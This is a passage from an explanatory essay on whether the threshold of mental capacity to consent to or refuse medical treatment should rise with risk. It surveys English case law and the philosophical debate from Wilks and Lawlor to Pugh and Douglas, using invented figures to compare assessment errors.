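Nurses, doctors and relatives make most decisions about capacity without going to a judge. The Act protects them from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether someone has capacity, reasonably believe that the person lacks it, and act in the person's best interests. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so it can depend on the risk.

Shipsides and colleagues say that in an emergency, when treatment would save a patient's life and there is little time, a doctor needs only modest grounds for believing that the patient lacks capacity. They also say that the doctor needs better grounds for treating a patient as having capacity when respecting the patient's decision would put him in serious danger. They conclude that the Act allows a "risk-investment" scale, the rising-scrutiny version.

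That description understates the effect of risk. If a doctor can override a drowsy man's refusal of surgery on weaker evidence of incapacity because he might die, the risk has changed the evidence she needs as well as the effort she must make. So something like the rule in the bottom row of the table survives outside court, and it makes refusals of life-saving treatment easier to override. The Act limits this effect, since a doctor who relies on this protection should be ready to justify her conclusion to a judge, but few such cases reach court.

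The duty to investigate more carefully comes partly from the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention that protects the right to life in Britain and most of Europe. In Arskaya v Ukraine (2013), a man known as S repeatedly refused life-saving treatment while showing symptoms of a mental disorder. His doctors accepted his refusals without first establishing whether they were valid, and he died. The court found that this failure breached the right to life. It did not say that the doctors should have treated him even if his refusals were valid, or that he needed exceptional abilities to refuse.

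In Traskunova v Russia (2022), doctors invited a woman whose mental illness had worsened during a clinical trial to join a second one. She agreed, and died after taking part. The court found no evidence that the doctors had properly assessed whether she could make a rational decision about continuing, and it called for mentally ill patients' capacity to be "objectively established" before they enter trials.

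In both cases the doctors had reason to doubt the patient's capacity because of the patient's mental state, and reason to resolve that doubt because of the stakes, whether the patient had accepted or refused treatment. The President's Commission had been content for doctors not to question patients who accept their advice. Traskunova shows that this is dangerous when the treatment itself is risky.

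The Court of Appeal strengthened the duty to assess capacity in September 2026. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), the local council in TDB v Haringey had assessed a man's need for care without assessing his capacity. The first judge thought this lawful because the law presumes that adults have capacity. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that whenever there is reason to doubt someone's capacity, a suitably qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing the person's needs. Lord Justice Baker accepted that this might mean extra work and cost for councils but thought it would make their assessments more accurate.

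TDB requires officials to look into a person's capacity when there is doubt about it, rather than when there is danger, so the case does not create a sliding scale based on risk. It does stop officials from using the presumption of capacity as an excuse not to investigate. The presumption settles who has to prove incapacity in a dispute, but it does not establish whether a person understands what a social worker is offering.

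Official guidance does not yet reflect the rulings. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the government has not revised the main Code since 2007, and that it consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025 ministers announced another consultation, on safeguards for people deprived of their liberty, which is meant to feed into a new Code. The scope and date of that Code are unclear. The Supreme Court's judgment of 2 June 2026, which led to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026), dealt with a different question, when care amounts to detention. Staff therefore still work from the ambiguous advice that understanding is "even more important" when the consequences are grave. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted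 dying* (2026) explains that the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would allow assisted dying, refers directly to the Act. The same test would therefore apply to people who ask for it.

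## Can the standard itself rise with risk? The dispute from 1997 to 2022

English law now leaves little room for a threshold that rises with danger, but philosophers continued to defend one. Buchanan and Brock had justified the rising-ability version by balancing a patient's freedom against her welfare. The Canadian philosopher Ian Wilks instead based his defence on what it takes to know that an option is good.

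### Knowing that the safe option is good

Wilks wrote *The Debate over Risk‐related Standards of Competence* to answer Wicclair's objection that Brock's standard would let a patient be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. He considers a choice between a safe option with a modest benefit and a riskier one with a larger benefit. In his view, a person may need much less insight to see that the safe option is good than to judge whether the riskier one would be better still.

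A woman with a chronic illness might have to choose between staying on a drug that controls it and having a new operation that could cure or kill her. She knows from experience that the drug works. To judge whether the operation is better, she has to weigh the chance of a cure against the chance of death and decide how much a cure is worth to her. If she can't do that, Wilks would call her competent to consent to the drug but not to the operation.

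Wilks thought Pascal's Wager could have the same structure. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who cannot find out whether God exists should live as a believer, because he gives up little and may gain everything. Such a person can see that belief is a good bet without knowing whether unbelief would be a better one.

The argument produces an asymmetry only because the operation is harder to evaluate and so demands more of the woman. Supporters of a fixed standard already accept that harder judgements take more ability. They would object only that she faces a single comparison, so if she cannot tell whether the operation is better than the drug, she cannot tell whether the drug is better either. Wilks can reply that people often sensibly settle for something they know is good without knowing it is best.

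That reply is plausible for the woman but does not help with Joe. Refusing his operation is dangerous and offers him little, so he would not be gambling on a larger benefit. He can see the danger and the lack of benefit as easily as he can see that the operation is a good idea.

### The acrobat

Cale (1999) disagreed with Wilks in *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, and Wilks replied in the same issue of *Bioethics*. His reply contains the fullest version of his best-known example, "an acrobat of middling reliability". This acrobat would be foolhardy to walk a high wire without a safety net, but there is nothing wrong with his trying it with one. Wilks thinks that, in ordinary English, we can call him competent to walk the wire with a net but not without one.

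Lawlor wants the example to change only the danger. Fear might make a real acrobat wobble more without a net, and the walk would then be harder as well as more dangerous. So Lawlor imagines an acrobat who controls his fear perfectly and whose only weakness is his technique. He is equally likely to fall with or without the net, but only the fall without it would kill him. Lawlor also imagines a rope a few inches above the ground, which even a complete beginner is competent enough to try.

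In his 2015 paper on adolescents, Manson made two criticisms of the example. First, walking a wire is different from deciding to walk it. An acrobat may be foolish to go up without a net and still be competent to decide to, just as a patient may competently make an unwise decision. Second, walking with a net and walking without one are two tasks, while accepting and refusing a treatment are two answers to one question. Even if someone is competent to do only one of the tasks, it doesn't follow that a patient can be competent to give only one of the answers.

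Lawlor thinks the distinction between walking and deciding doesn't undermine Wilks's example, because Wilks was talking only about competence at walking. We can suppose that the acrobat is an excellent decision-maker and still say that he isn't a good enough walker to go without a net. Lawlor believes the point also applies to patients because deciding, like any other task, can vary in difficulty and in how much depends on it.

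The comparison therefore works only if competence to decide is one kind of competence among many, alongside competence to drive or to walk a wire. Lawlor assumes this at first, and his later critics dispute it. But he accepts that the objection about two tasks has merit, so he looks for an example with one decision and only two possible answers.

### Cake or death

He found it in a routine by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The Spanish Inquisition told its prisoners to talk or die, but Izzard imagines that an inquisition run by the Church of England would politely offer them cake or death, and everyone would choose cake.

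Lawlor uses the joke to separate four questions:

- How difficult is the decision?
- How much depends on it?
- How competent is the person?
- Is she competent enough to make this decision?

Choosing between cake and death is very easy, but a mistake would be fatal. Lawlor thinks it is coherent to set a low standard for someone who chooses cake and a higher one for someone who chooses death. A person of modest ability could then be competent to choose cake but not death, although the question and her ability are the same either way.

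He admits the example is bizarre, and compares it to a laboratory experiment that holds everything constant except the thing under study, whereas realistic cases would bring in other disagreements. He also specifies that the prisoner cannot turn down both options, since that would add a third and spoil the parallel with accepting or refusing treatment.

The example shows that the asymmetry is coherent, but it gives no reason to adopt it. Suppose a man knows exactly what cake and death are and asks for death. It is hard to say what he would gain from more ability, because he has nothing left to understand. Most people would hesitate to shoot him, but probably because his answer suggests that he misheard, is joking, or is in despair. Those are reasons to check whether he meets the ordinary standard, and they do not require a higher one.

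Lawlor describes a prisoner who asks for death because he speaks little English and thinks death may be less fattening than cake. According to Lawlor, this man would not have been competent to choose cake either, because no standard can be low enough to include people who don't understand the question. It would still be fine to give him cake, since it would do him no harm.

Lawlor uses this case against Wilks, who denied any real difference between checking a standard less carefully and lowering it. But the case also weakens Lawlor's own argument. If we may give cake to an incompetent man because cake is harmless, we don't need a low standard of competence to explain why we hand it over without asking questions. The same is true of Drane's patient who accepts a useful tablet with a nod.

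### Six asymmetries

Lawlor thinks much of the dispute comes from using "asymmetry" for several different things, and he distinguishes six. The table applies them to Joe, whom Lawlor does not discuss.

| Asymmetry | What it means in Joe's case | Lawlor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of competence | Joe is more able to accept the operation than to refuse it | False, and nobody defends it |
| Standards of competence | Joe needs more ability to refuse than to accept | Coherent and defensible, but of little importance once doctors know how able he is |
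| Choice | Joe has a choice, although his doctors will act only on a yes | Impossible |
| Permissibility | His doctors may follow his yes but not his no | Coherent; deceptive if they already know how able he is, justifiable if they don't |
| Legal rights | The law gives effect to his yes but not to his no | The same as for permissibility |
| Care in testing | His doctors test his competence more carefully if he says no | Justifiable, and the basis for justifying the asymmetries of permissibility and legal rights |

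In these terms, Lawlor's objection is that Harris's argument refutes only the asymmetry of degrees. Lawlor thinks Culver and Gert make the same mistake, as does Manson. Manson moves from the claim that deciding for or against a treatment takes the same comprehension to the claim that anyone competent to decide one way is competent to decide the other. The premise is about how much comprehension a person has, which is a matter of degree, while the conclusion is about whether she has enough to be competent.

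Lawlor also thinks that Manson and Harris agree more than they realise. Harris rejects an asymmetry of competence, and Manson defends adolescents' unequal powers without relying on one. Manson replied in *When is a choice not a choice?* that the point of his earlier paper had been to get away from competence.

He also objected to the idea that adolescents are "not permitted to refuse". An English court can authorise treatment only after an adolescent has said no, so the law must allow her to refuse, though she cannot make her refusal final. Likewise, the asymmetry of permissibility in the table concerns what doctors may do after Joe refuses, and Joe does nothing wrong by refusing.

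### Offering a choice with one permitted answer

Lawlor defends the asymmetry of standards and then argues that it achieves very little. Suppose Joe's doctors have established that his ability is 50, and he would need 30 to accept the operation and 70 to refuse it. If they ask whether he would like the operation, they will operate whatever he answers.

Lawlor calls an asymmetry of choice impossible rather than merely wrong, because a person who can have only one of two options has no choice between them. By asking Joe whether he wants the operation, the doctors lead him to believe that the decision is his, but he can choose only whether to have the operation willingly or by force. So even if a higher standard for refusing is right, doctors who already know that Joe falls between the two standards cannot ask him without deceiving him.

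Manson sharpened the argument with his idea of a sham offer, which is made with no intention of acting on one of the possible answers. A host with no coffee makes a sham offer if he asks a guest whether she wants tea or coffee, meaning to bring tea either way. Admitting this to her does not help, because an offer that comes with a warning that the answer will make no difference is self-defeating, like asking somebody the time and adding that one doesn't want to know. Manson agrees with Lawlor that a doctor deceives an ordinary adult by proposing treatment while meaning to go ahead whatever she says.

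Defenders of the rising-ability version have a partial answer. When Joe refuses and fails the higher standard, the decision passes to a surrogate, his sister. His doctors can therefore honestly tell him that they will operate if he says yes and ask his sister to decide if he says no. This is a real offer as long as she might uphold his refusal. But a surrogate will nearly always agree to a safe operation that may save a life, and the more predictable her agreement is, the closer the offer comes to being a sham.

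Lawlor sees no deception when doctors don't yet know how able the patient is to decide. His example is Wilks's 76-year-old, whose competence nobody questions unless he refuses treatment. The staff can tell him openly that they will treat him if he agrees but may need to find out more about his competence before following a refusal.

Doctors can be honest with the patient here only if they ask for his decision before assessing him. Culver and Gert had recommended assessing first, so that the patient's answer could not affect the verdict. Asking first also works only until the patient refuses and a test puts him between the two standards. The doctors then know his level of ability and cannot offer him the treatment again as though the decision were his. The practice also doesn't need two standards, because doctors could examine refusals more carefully while holding them to the same threshold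 as acceptances. This is one reason several later writers preferred to raise the evidence or the scrutiny rather than the standard.

### From a scale of risk to a scale of difficulty

Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, replied to Lawlor in *Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense* (2022). They deny that competence should depend on risk at all.

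Pickering and colleagues suspect that people who share Wilks's intuition about the acrobat are confusing competence with safety, since a net makes him safer but no better at walking. According to Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, their main point is that defenders of the rising-ability version cannot rely on intuitions about cases alone and must also explain why risk is relevant. Pickering and colleagues see "no logical connection" between the riskiness of a choice and the capacity it requires. Douglas agrees that Lawlor needs to explain the connection, though he looks for an explanation in the way assessors test for competence.

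Pickering and colleagues describe Lawlor's view as a two-scale approach. One scale ranks choices by risk, from harmless to deadly, and the other ranks them by difficulty. A standard of competence is a point on the difficulty scale, since it sets how hard a decision a person must be able to make. The rising-ability version uses a choice's risk to fix that point. Pickering and colleagues argue that there is no rational way to do this. The difficulty of the choice itself cannot link risk to the standard, because people often face hard decisions between low-risk options and easy decisions between high-risk ones.

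Suppose, using invented figures, that a person with an ability of 30 can just manage a decision with a difficulty of 30. Choosing among five hay fever treatments, each with different small drawbacks, might have a difficulty of 60 and almost no risk. If risk alone set the standard, it might be only 30, and a patient with an ability of 40 would count as competent to make a decision she cannot follow. Lawlor's remarks about the prisoner with little English rule this out, so difficulty must set a minimum standard, which risk can only raise.

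Joe's decision might have a difficulty of 30. If he needs an ability of 70 to refuse, risk has added 40 points to the requirement, and he has to be able to make a far harder decision than the one he faces. Defenders of the rising-ability version have to explain why he needs the extra 40 points.

Pickering and colleagues' objection applies to more standards than the asymmetry objection does. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* argues that Wicclair's point rules out splitting the authority to choose into an authority to accept and an authority to refuse, but allows a higher standard when the whole decision is riskier. Such a standard would treat Joe's two answers alike, but it would still have to turn an amount of risk into an amount of ability, so Pickering and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

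The best answer is probably that extra ability provides a margin for error. A patient may get a decision wrong even when it is within her ability, and people with more ability presumably make fewer such mistakes. A choice counts as mistaken here if it goes against what the patient herself cares about. For simplicity, patients are assumed to make mistakes equally often when they accept and when they refuse. The mistake rates below are invented, and Joe's risks are the same as before, 1% if he accepts and 60% if he refuses.

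| Ability | Share of choices that are mistaken | Chance of making a mistaken acceptance and dying | Chance of making a mistaken refusal and dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The last two columns multiply the share of mistaken choices by the risk of the option chosen. Suppose the rule is that a patient's choice should stand only if her chance of dying through a mistake is below 1%. An ability of 30 is then enough to accept the operation, but of the three levels only 70 is enough to refuse it. The rule thus derives the two thresholds in Joe's case from the risks. If Pickering and colleagues mean that no such rule is possible, they claim too much.

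However, the rule's 1% limit comes from neither scale. With a 3% limit, an ability of 50 would be enough and Joe could go home. Somebody has to decide how many deaths by mistake are tolerable, and this has nothing to do with how much ability Joe's decision takes. Also, 96 of every 100 refusals by people with Joe's ability would be faithful to what those people care about, but the rule overrides all 100 to prevent the four mistakes. Buchanan and Brock could defend that tradeoff, but a soft paternalist will find it much harder to accept.

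### Deciding safely and deciding for oneself

Pugh explains why the comparison with acrobats fails for anyone who bases competence on autonomy. He sympathises with Pickering and colleagues' complaint that Lawlor assumes what the examples are meant to prove, by building safety into competence from the start. But he thinks Lawlor can reply that competence at tightrope walking partly means being able to cross without seriously hurting oneself, so critics should explain why safety isn't also part of competence at making decisions.

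Pugh answers that autonomy depends on how a person reaches a decision, not on its outcome. She must, for example, understand the relevant information. An autonomous decision can therefore do her great harm. A person may be able to decide autonomously without being able to decide safely, whereas a competent tightrope walker must be able to walk the rope safely.

A Jehovah's Witness who understands his situation, refuses blood and dies has not failed at deciding in the way that an acrobat who falls has failed at walking. For a decision-maker, the equivalent of falling would be choosing something at odds with his own values. A patient who badly wants to live but refuses an operation because he has misunderstood the risks has failed in this sense, even if he happens to survive.

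Pugh considers two arguments for bringing safety back into competence. The first is that we respect autonomous choices only because they are a reliable guide to what is good for people. But Dworkin's smoker, whom we leave alone although he knows that smoking is bad for him, suggests that we have other reasons to respect them. The second is that concern for a patient's welfare can settle whether to respect her autonomous choice, but that is hard paternalism.

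Pugh says only that a theory of risk-relative standards must either be consistent with the assumptions behind this argument or explain why they are wrong, and does not defend the assumptions themselves. This challenge is a problem for a soft paternalist like Feinberg, but not for Buchanan and Brock, who consider a patient's welfare when they set the standard.

*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a different kind of risk-sensitive standard. The paper treats competence as a criterion for distributing the authority to decide, and holds that the criterion fails unless it gives authority to everyone who we think, before adopting any theory, should make their own healthcare decisions. If our ordinary judgements about who should decide vary with risk, the criterion should too. But critics of the rising-ability version do not share those judgements. Culver and Gert's case against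 it rests entirely on patients whose competence, in their judgement, stays the same when the danger changes.

### Gray's reply and the second paper

Gray objected to Pickering and colleagues on different grounds in *Capacity and decision making* (2022). Gray reads them as holding that only the decision-maker's capacity determines whether a decision should stand. Gray argues that this leaves out whoever thinks the decision unwise, and that a patient's decision in healthcare always affects other people. Gray proposes to judge such decisions by the quality of care, balancing the patient's experience, the wise use of resources, the effect on public health and the experience of clinicians.

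Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, replied that they had never denied that medical decisions are complicated or that they involve many values. They then used Gray's idea of quality of care to construct an argument for a standard that rises with risk, but found it no more persuasive than other defenders' arguments.

They were right not to be persuaded, because Gray's four considerations bear on whether doctors should act on a patient's decision, not on how able she is to make it. A health authority may have good reason to isolate a patient who has a dangerous infection and refuses isolation, because she threatens other people, but the threat does not make her less competent. The four considerations also do not rise and fall with the risk to the patient. Someone who refuses a very expensive operation may die, but she also saves the hospital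 money, so if the wise use of resources helped to set the standard, the standard would sometimes be lower for a fatal refusal.

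## Asking for better evidence instead of more ability, 1999 to 2025

Most critics of the view that riskier choices require more ability would still let Joe's doctors assess his refusal more carefully than his acceptance, or be surer of his competence before sending him home. Berens and Kim found that every publication supporting only a demand for more evidence dates from 1990 or later, the year Culver and Gert published their objection to the asymmetry. Supporters of the evidence-only view can agree with the common feeling that danger matters without having to defend a standard of ability that changes with risk.

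Wicclair held this position in 1991, and Gita Cale took it up in 1999 in her answer to Wilks. She argued that tying competence to outcomes brings the assessor's values into a judgement that should concern only the patient's abilities. Joseph DeMarco, whom Shipsides and colleagues cite as a defender of the rising-evidence version, joined the critics in 2002. He objected, among other things, that a moving threshold makes meaningless the promise that doctors will not overrule competent patients. A doctor who may raise the standard until her patient fails it can overrule him without breaking that promise, whereas under a fixed threshold she would break it by overruling a patient who met the threshold, even if she thought him incompetent.

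Abraham Graber gave the position another basis in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*. He thinks it makes no sense to call someone competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. He derives the demand for more evidence from the presumption of competence and the reasonable person standard, which measures choices and explanations against what a reasonable person would want. One way to combine these ideas is to start by presuming that everyone is competent. A reasonable person would usually accept a safe operation that may save his life, so a refusal gives the doctor some reason to doubt the presumption, and she needs other evidence to restore it.

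Some invented figures illustrate how much she might learn about a patient's competence from a refusal. Suppose that surgeons offer an operation like Joe's to 2,000 patients, of whom 1,900 are competent. Eighty of the competent patients refuse, and so do 20 of the 100 who are not competent. Then 1,820 of the 1,900 patients who accept are competent (96%), compared with 80 of the 100 who refuse (80%).

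A doctor who knows nothing about a patient except his answer should therefore be less sure of his competence if he refuses, because refusing is unusual among competent people, not because it is dangerous. If competent and incompetent patients refused equally often, a refusal would not be evidence of incompetence, even if it were deadly. Competent Jehovah's Witnesses regularly refuse blood, so a Witness's refusal is hardly evidence of incompetence. Read this way, Graber's two ideas explain why a doctor may have less evidence of competence after a refusal, but not why she should need more of it when the refusal is deadly. Explaining that requires the claim that some mistakes are worse than others.

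### Wilks's exam

Wilks doubted that keeping the threshold fixed achieves anything. In his reply to Cale, which Lawlor quotes, he argued that if we don't check carefully whether people meet a standard, those who fall short will pass, and the effect is the same as holding them to a lower one. A teacher who sets an easier exam is "actually lowering the standard" her students have to meet, not just checking them less carefully.

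Lawlor answers with his prisoner who does not know the word "death". Checking the prisoner's competence less carefully could not make him competent to choose cake. Lawlor adds that a higher standard for refusing can lead doctors to deceive a patient in a way that more careful checking does not, so the two cannot be the same.

In Pugh's account of the exam, a teacher must decide what counts as learning the material well enough to pass before she can write one. The exam is her way of finding the students who have learnt it that well. If she sets easy questions, other students will also pass, but by mistake, since an easier exam doesn't change what they have learnt.

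A careless exam differs from an easy one. Suppose students pass if they get more than half the questions right, and the questions are a random sample of the course. A student who knows 60% of the course passes a five-question exam 68% of the time, and one who knows 40% passes it 32% of the time. With 101 questions, the figures are about 98% and 2%. The short exam is less careful, so it passes more weak students, but it also fails about a third of the good ones, whereas an easy exam fails hardly anybody.

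Wilks is closer to the truth about hospitals than about schools, though. A nurse who treats a 76-year-old when he says yes does not assess his competence at all, and he counts as competent because the law presumes he is. Without an assessment, he cannot be found incompetent. So for patients who agree with their doctors, less careful assessment does work like a lower standard. The best defence of this is Lawlor's remark about the cake, that less careful assessment usually does no harm if the patient turns out to be incompetent.

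In Pugh's main example against Wilks, people become infectious when their viral load reaches 100, but the only available test shows whether it is above 50. The authorities must decide whether to quarantine everyone who tests positive, including people with loads above 50 but below 100, who are not infectious. The decision depends on how important it is to find the infectious people, how many harmless people the test will catch, and how much quarantine will burden them. None of this changes the viral load at which a person becomes infectious.

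Then the virus mutates, and a load of 50 becomes enough to make someone infectious. The same test puts the same people in quarantine, but now none of them is there by mistake. A quarantine that was too unfair to justify before the mutation may now be justified. If being infectious only meant being treated as infectious, the mutation would have made no difference.

This is a good answer to Wilks if competence, like a viral load, has a threshold that does not depend on how we treat people. Douglas thinks it does, because how much ability a person needs for an autonomous decision depends on which theory of autonomy is correct, and we cannot choose it. But Buchanan and Brock thought that setting the threshold already involves weighing freedom against welfare, and that no weighting is uniquely correct. On their view, there is no equivalent of the load of 100 until somebody has done the weighing,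 so before then a test result cannot be wrong about whether a person meets the threshold. Pugh's example will persuade people who, like him, base competence on autonomy, but it gives others no reason to do so.

### The price of each mistake

The argument that some mistakes are worse than others dates back to the sliding scale. Drane wrote in 1984 that a good assessment should avoid both excluding competent people from decisions and leaving incompetent people to suffer from bad ones. Berens and Kim list seven publications that defend a rising threshold by weighing these two errors, but note that few explain the weighing in detail. One exception they mention is a 2004 paper by the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan, who is not the Buchanan who wrote with Brock.

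Buchanan (2006), in *Competency to Stand Trial and the Seriousness of the Charge*, applied the argument to criminal defendants. A court must not try someone who cannot understand the proceedings or help with his defence. Buchanan thought a psychiatrist should expect more of a defendant who faces a grave charge, for the same reason that walkers keep further from the edge of a path when the gentle slope beside it turns into a precipice.

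When a defendant faces greater harm, Buchanan would have the assessor be more confident that he has the usual capacity, rather than balance his autonomy against the harm and require more capacity. An assessor who balances the two seldom knows how likely a conviction is or what a sentence would do to the defendant, and she has no unit for comparing capacity with harm. Requiring more capacity also conflicts with Godinez v. Moran (1993), in which the US Supreme Court held that the same standard of competence applies to standing trial, pleading guilty and giving up the right to a lawyer. Buchanan's approach avoids this conflict because it doesn't change the standard.

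Buchanan admits that psychiatrists who insist on more confidence will wrongly find more defendants incompetent. He argues that being held in a hospital is usually less bad than being tried and sentenced, and that a later assessment can correct the mistake. His comparison of harms may carry over to Joe, since most people would think a needless death worse than a safe but unwanted operation. His point about correcting mistakes does not, because a later assessment cannot undo an operation.

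Douglas made a similar argument about treatment in 2022, in his comment on the exchange between Lawlor and Pickering and colleagues. He distinguishes the true standard of competence, which is the ability a person needs to decide autonomously, from the test for competence, which is what she has to show before others will treat her decision as autonomous. A test might be a minimum score on the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that rates a patient's decision-making abilities. We need a test because we are uncertain how able a particular patient is and how able she has to be. We can't choose the true standard, but we can choose the test's pass mark, and we could set it higher for refusing treatment than for accepting it.

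Douglas does so because doctors usually offer only treatments that are good for the patient. If an incompetent patient accepts and the doctors wrongly honour her choice, she gets a treatment she should have had anyway. If she refuses and they wrongly honour that, she goes without it. Wrongly honouring a refusal is therefore worse than wrongly honouring an acceptance, and it makes sense to try harder to avoid it.

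### Pugh's objection

Pugh objects that Douglas overlooks how bad it is to override a competent patient's refusal. Doctors who do this interfere with the body of someone who had the right to stop them and wanted to use it. Pugh had raised a similar objection in 2020 to the argument in Buchanan's 2004 paper. He adds that this mistake may also be worse when the stakes are higher, because a grave decision does more to determine whether a person lives by her own values. His example is women whose doctors wrongly overrode their refusals of obstetric interventions.

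The charge is not quite fair. Douglas does say that wrongly overriding a patient disrespects her autonomy, and that whoever sets the test should consider both mistakes. But he does not compare how bad it is to wrongly judge a patient incompetent after she accepts treatment with how bad it is after she refuses. If doctors wrongly judge Joe incompetent after he has said yes, his sister will agree to the operation and he will get what he wanted. If they wrongly judge him incompetent after he has said no, they may operate on him against his will. So wrongly judging him incompetent, like wrongly judging him competent, is worse when he refuses.

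Douglas's conclusion can still hold. Wrongly honouring an acceptance does almost no harm, so there is almost no reason to make the test for accepting hard. Wrongly honouring a refusal can kill the patient, so there is some reason to make the test for refusing harder. This is true even if wrongly overriding a refusal is worse than wrongly honouring one. But the argument does not establish how much harder the test should be, which is what matters for someone in Joe's position.

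### A hundred refusals

An invented example shows why the pass mark matters. Of the 100 patients who refused the operation, 80 are competent and 20 are not. Their doctors can use a quick test, marked leniently or strictly, or a thorough test that takes much longer.

| Test | Wrongly honoured | Wrongly overridden | Refusals that stand | Share of these from competent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
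| Quick, low pass mark | 10 | 4 | 86 | 88% |
| Quick, high pass mark | 2 | 20 | 62 | 97% |
| Thorough, low pass mark | 2 | 4 | 78 | 97% |

Raising the pass mark on the quick test prevents 8 wrongly honoured refusals but causes 16 more wrongly overridden ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly honouring a refusal is more than twice as bad as wrongly overriding one. With the high mark, doctors overrule 38 patients, 20 of whom were competent to refuse.

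Pugh holds that respecting autonomous choices takes priority over promoting welfare, so he cannot agree with those who think a preventable death is easily more than twice as bad as an unwanted operation. On his view, wrongly overriding a refusal is at least as bad as wrongly honouring one, so raising the pass mark here does more harm than good.

His principle is too strong if we take it strictly. Every test sometimes fails a competent person. If no gain in welfare could justify that, doctors should abandon tests and honour every refusal, including those of patients who are probably confused. Giving priority to autonomy is a clear rule when doctors know that a patient is competent. When they don't know, they risk either overriding a competent patient or honouring an incompetent patient's refusal, and they need some idea of how bad each mistake is.

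Suppose doctors accept Buchanan's demand for confidence and want to be at least 95% sure that a patient whose refusal they honour is competent. The last column of the table shows that they can achieve this either by marking strictly or by testing thoroughly. Both methods give the same confidence, but strict marking overrides 16 more competent people. If "more confidence" means requiring a better score on the same test, Wilks is right that it amounts to a higher standard in practice. Buchanan's demand avoids Wilks's objection only if it requires the assessor to gather more evidence.

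### Pugh's alternative

In a paper published online in October 2024 and in print in 2025, Pugh recommends keeping the pass mark the same for accepting and refusing, but requiring better evidence about whether the patient reaches it as the risk rises. He calls moving the pass mark "a somewhat blunt tool" because it can only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. He expects better evidence to make both mistakes rarer. The table supports a more cautious conclusion, since its thorough test overrides as many competent patients as the lenient quick one.

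He illustrates the idea with a case adapted from the Code of Practice to the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot has agreed, after long discussion and on his daughter's recommendation, to move into a care home. Then he breaks his leg, and in hospital he says he doesn't want to go back there. The nurses think he is depressed and confused and may not understand the dangers of living at home. They could ask a specialist in old-age psychiatry to see him, talk to his daughter about what he has wanted in the past, or give him psychometric tests.

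Each of these might correct a mistake in either direction. The psychiatrist might find that Elliot is not depressed, and so stop the nurses from overriding a competent man. His daughter might report that everything he now says contradicts what he has told her for months, which would be a reason to talk to him further before letting him go home. She would not be a neutral witness, since the care home was her idea. Whether a change of mind counts against Elliot also depends on what one thinks autonomy is. Pugh accepts this, and thinks philosophers should now spend more time on what counts as good evidence of competence, which they cannot settle without saying what abilities autonomy requires.

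Pugh gives reasons not to collect better evidence of competence for every patient. Thorough assessments use staff whom other patients need. The patient has to turn up for them, may not want them, and may find it very distressing that people doubt her competence. She may even lose trust in her own judgement, and some theories of autonomy hold that people cannot govern themselves without that trust.

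If a thorough assessment takes three hours, assessing the 100 of the 2,000 patients who refuse takes 300 hours and prevents eight wrongly honoured refusals, or 37.5 hours for each one prevented. Assessing the 1,900 who accept takes 5,700 hours. It would identify most of the 80 who are not competent, but their relatives would then agree to the same operation. Pugh's rule directs the effort to refusals because wrongly honouring a refusal and wrongly overriding one both matter. When accepting is the dangerous choice, as it may be in a drug trial, by the same reasoning the people who accept should be assessed thoroughly.

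Pugh's rule depends on thorough assessments being more accurate. He argues that if they weren't, there would be little point in assessing anybody instead of guessing. That is a good reason to think that some assessment is better than none, but it doesn't show that a third interview improves on the second. Pugh mentions that there is no gold standard for assessing capacity, so nobody can check assessors' verdicts against the truth or produce figures like those in the table for real tests.

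To make both mistakes rarer, doctors have to re-examine the patients who failed the quick test as well as those who passed and still refuse. Re-examining only the second group can turn passes into failures but cannot correct the results of the four competent patients who failed. A hospital worried about preventable deaths has less reason to re-examine the patients who failed, because they will get their operations.

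### What is left of the asymmetry

With a fixed threshold, Joe's answer cannot affect whether he is competent, but it can affect whether his doctors assess his competence. They will if he refuses treatment, but probably won't if he accepts it.

The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim quote, concludes that if the investigation finds the patient incompetent, the result "holds for the consent as well as for the refusal". Suppose Joe refuses, fails a thorough test, and then changes his mind. His consent no longer authorises the operation, and his doctors need his sister's agreement. She will give it, so he gets the operation either way, but his doctors do not treat him as competent to accept it. Supporters of a fixed threshold must also admit that the 80 incompetent patients who accepted at once did not give valid consent, even though the operation was good for them.

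Pugh claims even less for his own view. He says it implies only that there are strong reasons to get better evidence about riskier decisions. It does not settle which choices doctors should offer, whether they should honour a patient's consent but not a refusal, or what legal rights patients should have.

That leaves open what to do when no more evidence is available. Suppose a psychiatrist has spent an afternoon with Joe, spoken to his sister and asked a colleague for a second opinion, and thinks he is 70% likely to be competent. If she overrides his refusal, she has a 70% chance of overriding a competent man. If she honours it, she has a 30% chance of letting an incompetent man go home to die. If the second mistake is twice as bad as the first, she should honour his refusal, because 30% times two is less than 70%. If it is three times as bad, she should override him.

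The same calculation gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is competent, and suppose that wrongly honouring his refusal is *r* times as bad as wrongly overriding it. Overriding has an expected loss of *p*, and honouring has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *r*, so the psychiatrist should honour the refusal if *p* is greater than *r* / (1 + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities that English judges use. It rises to 75% if wrongly honouring is three times as bad, and to 95% if it is 19 times as bad. If wrongly overriding is twice as bad as wrongly honouring, the threshold falls to 33%, and she should honour the refusals of some patients who are probably not competent.

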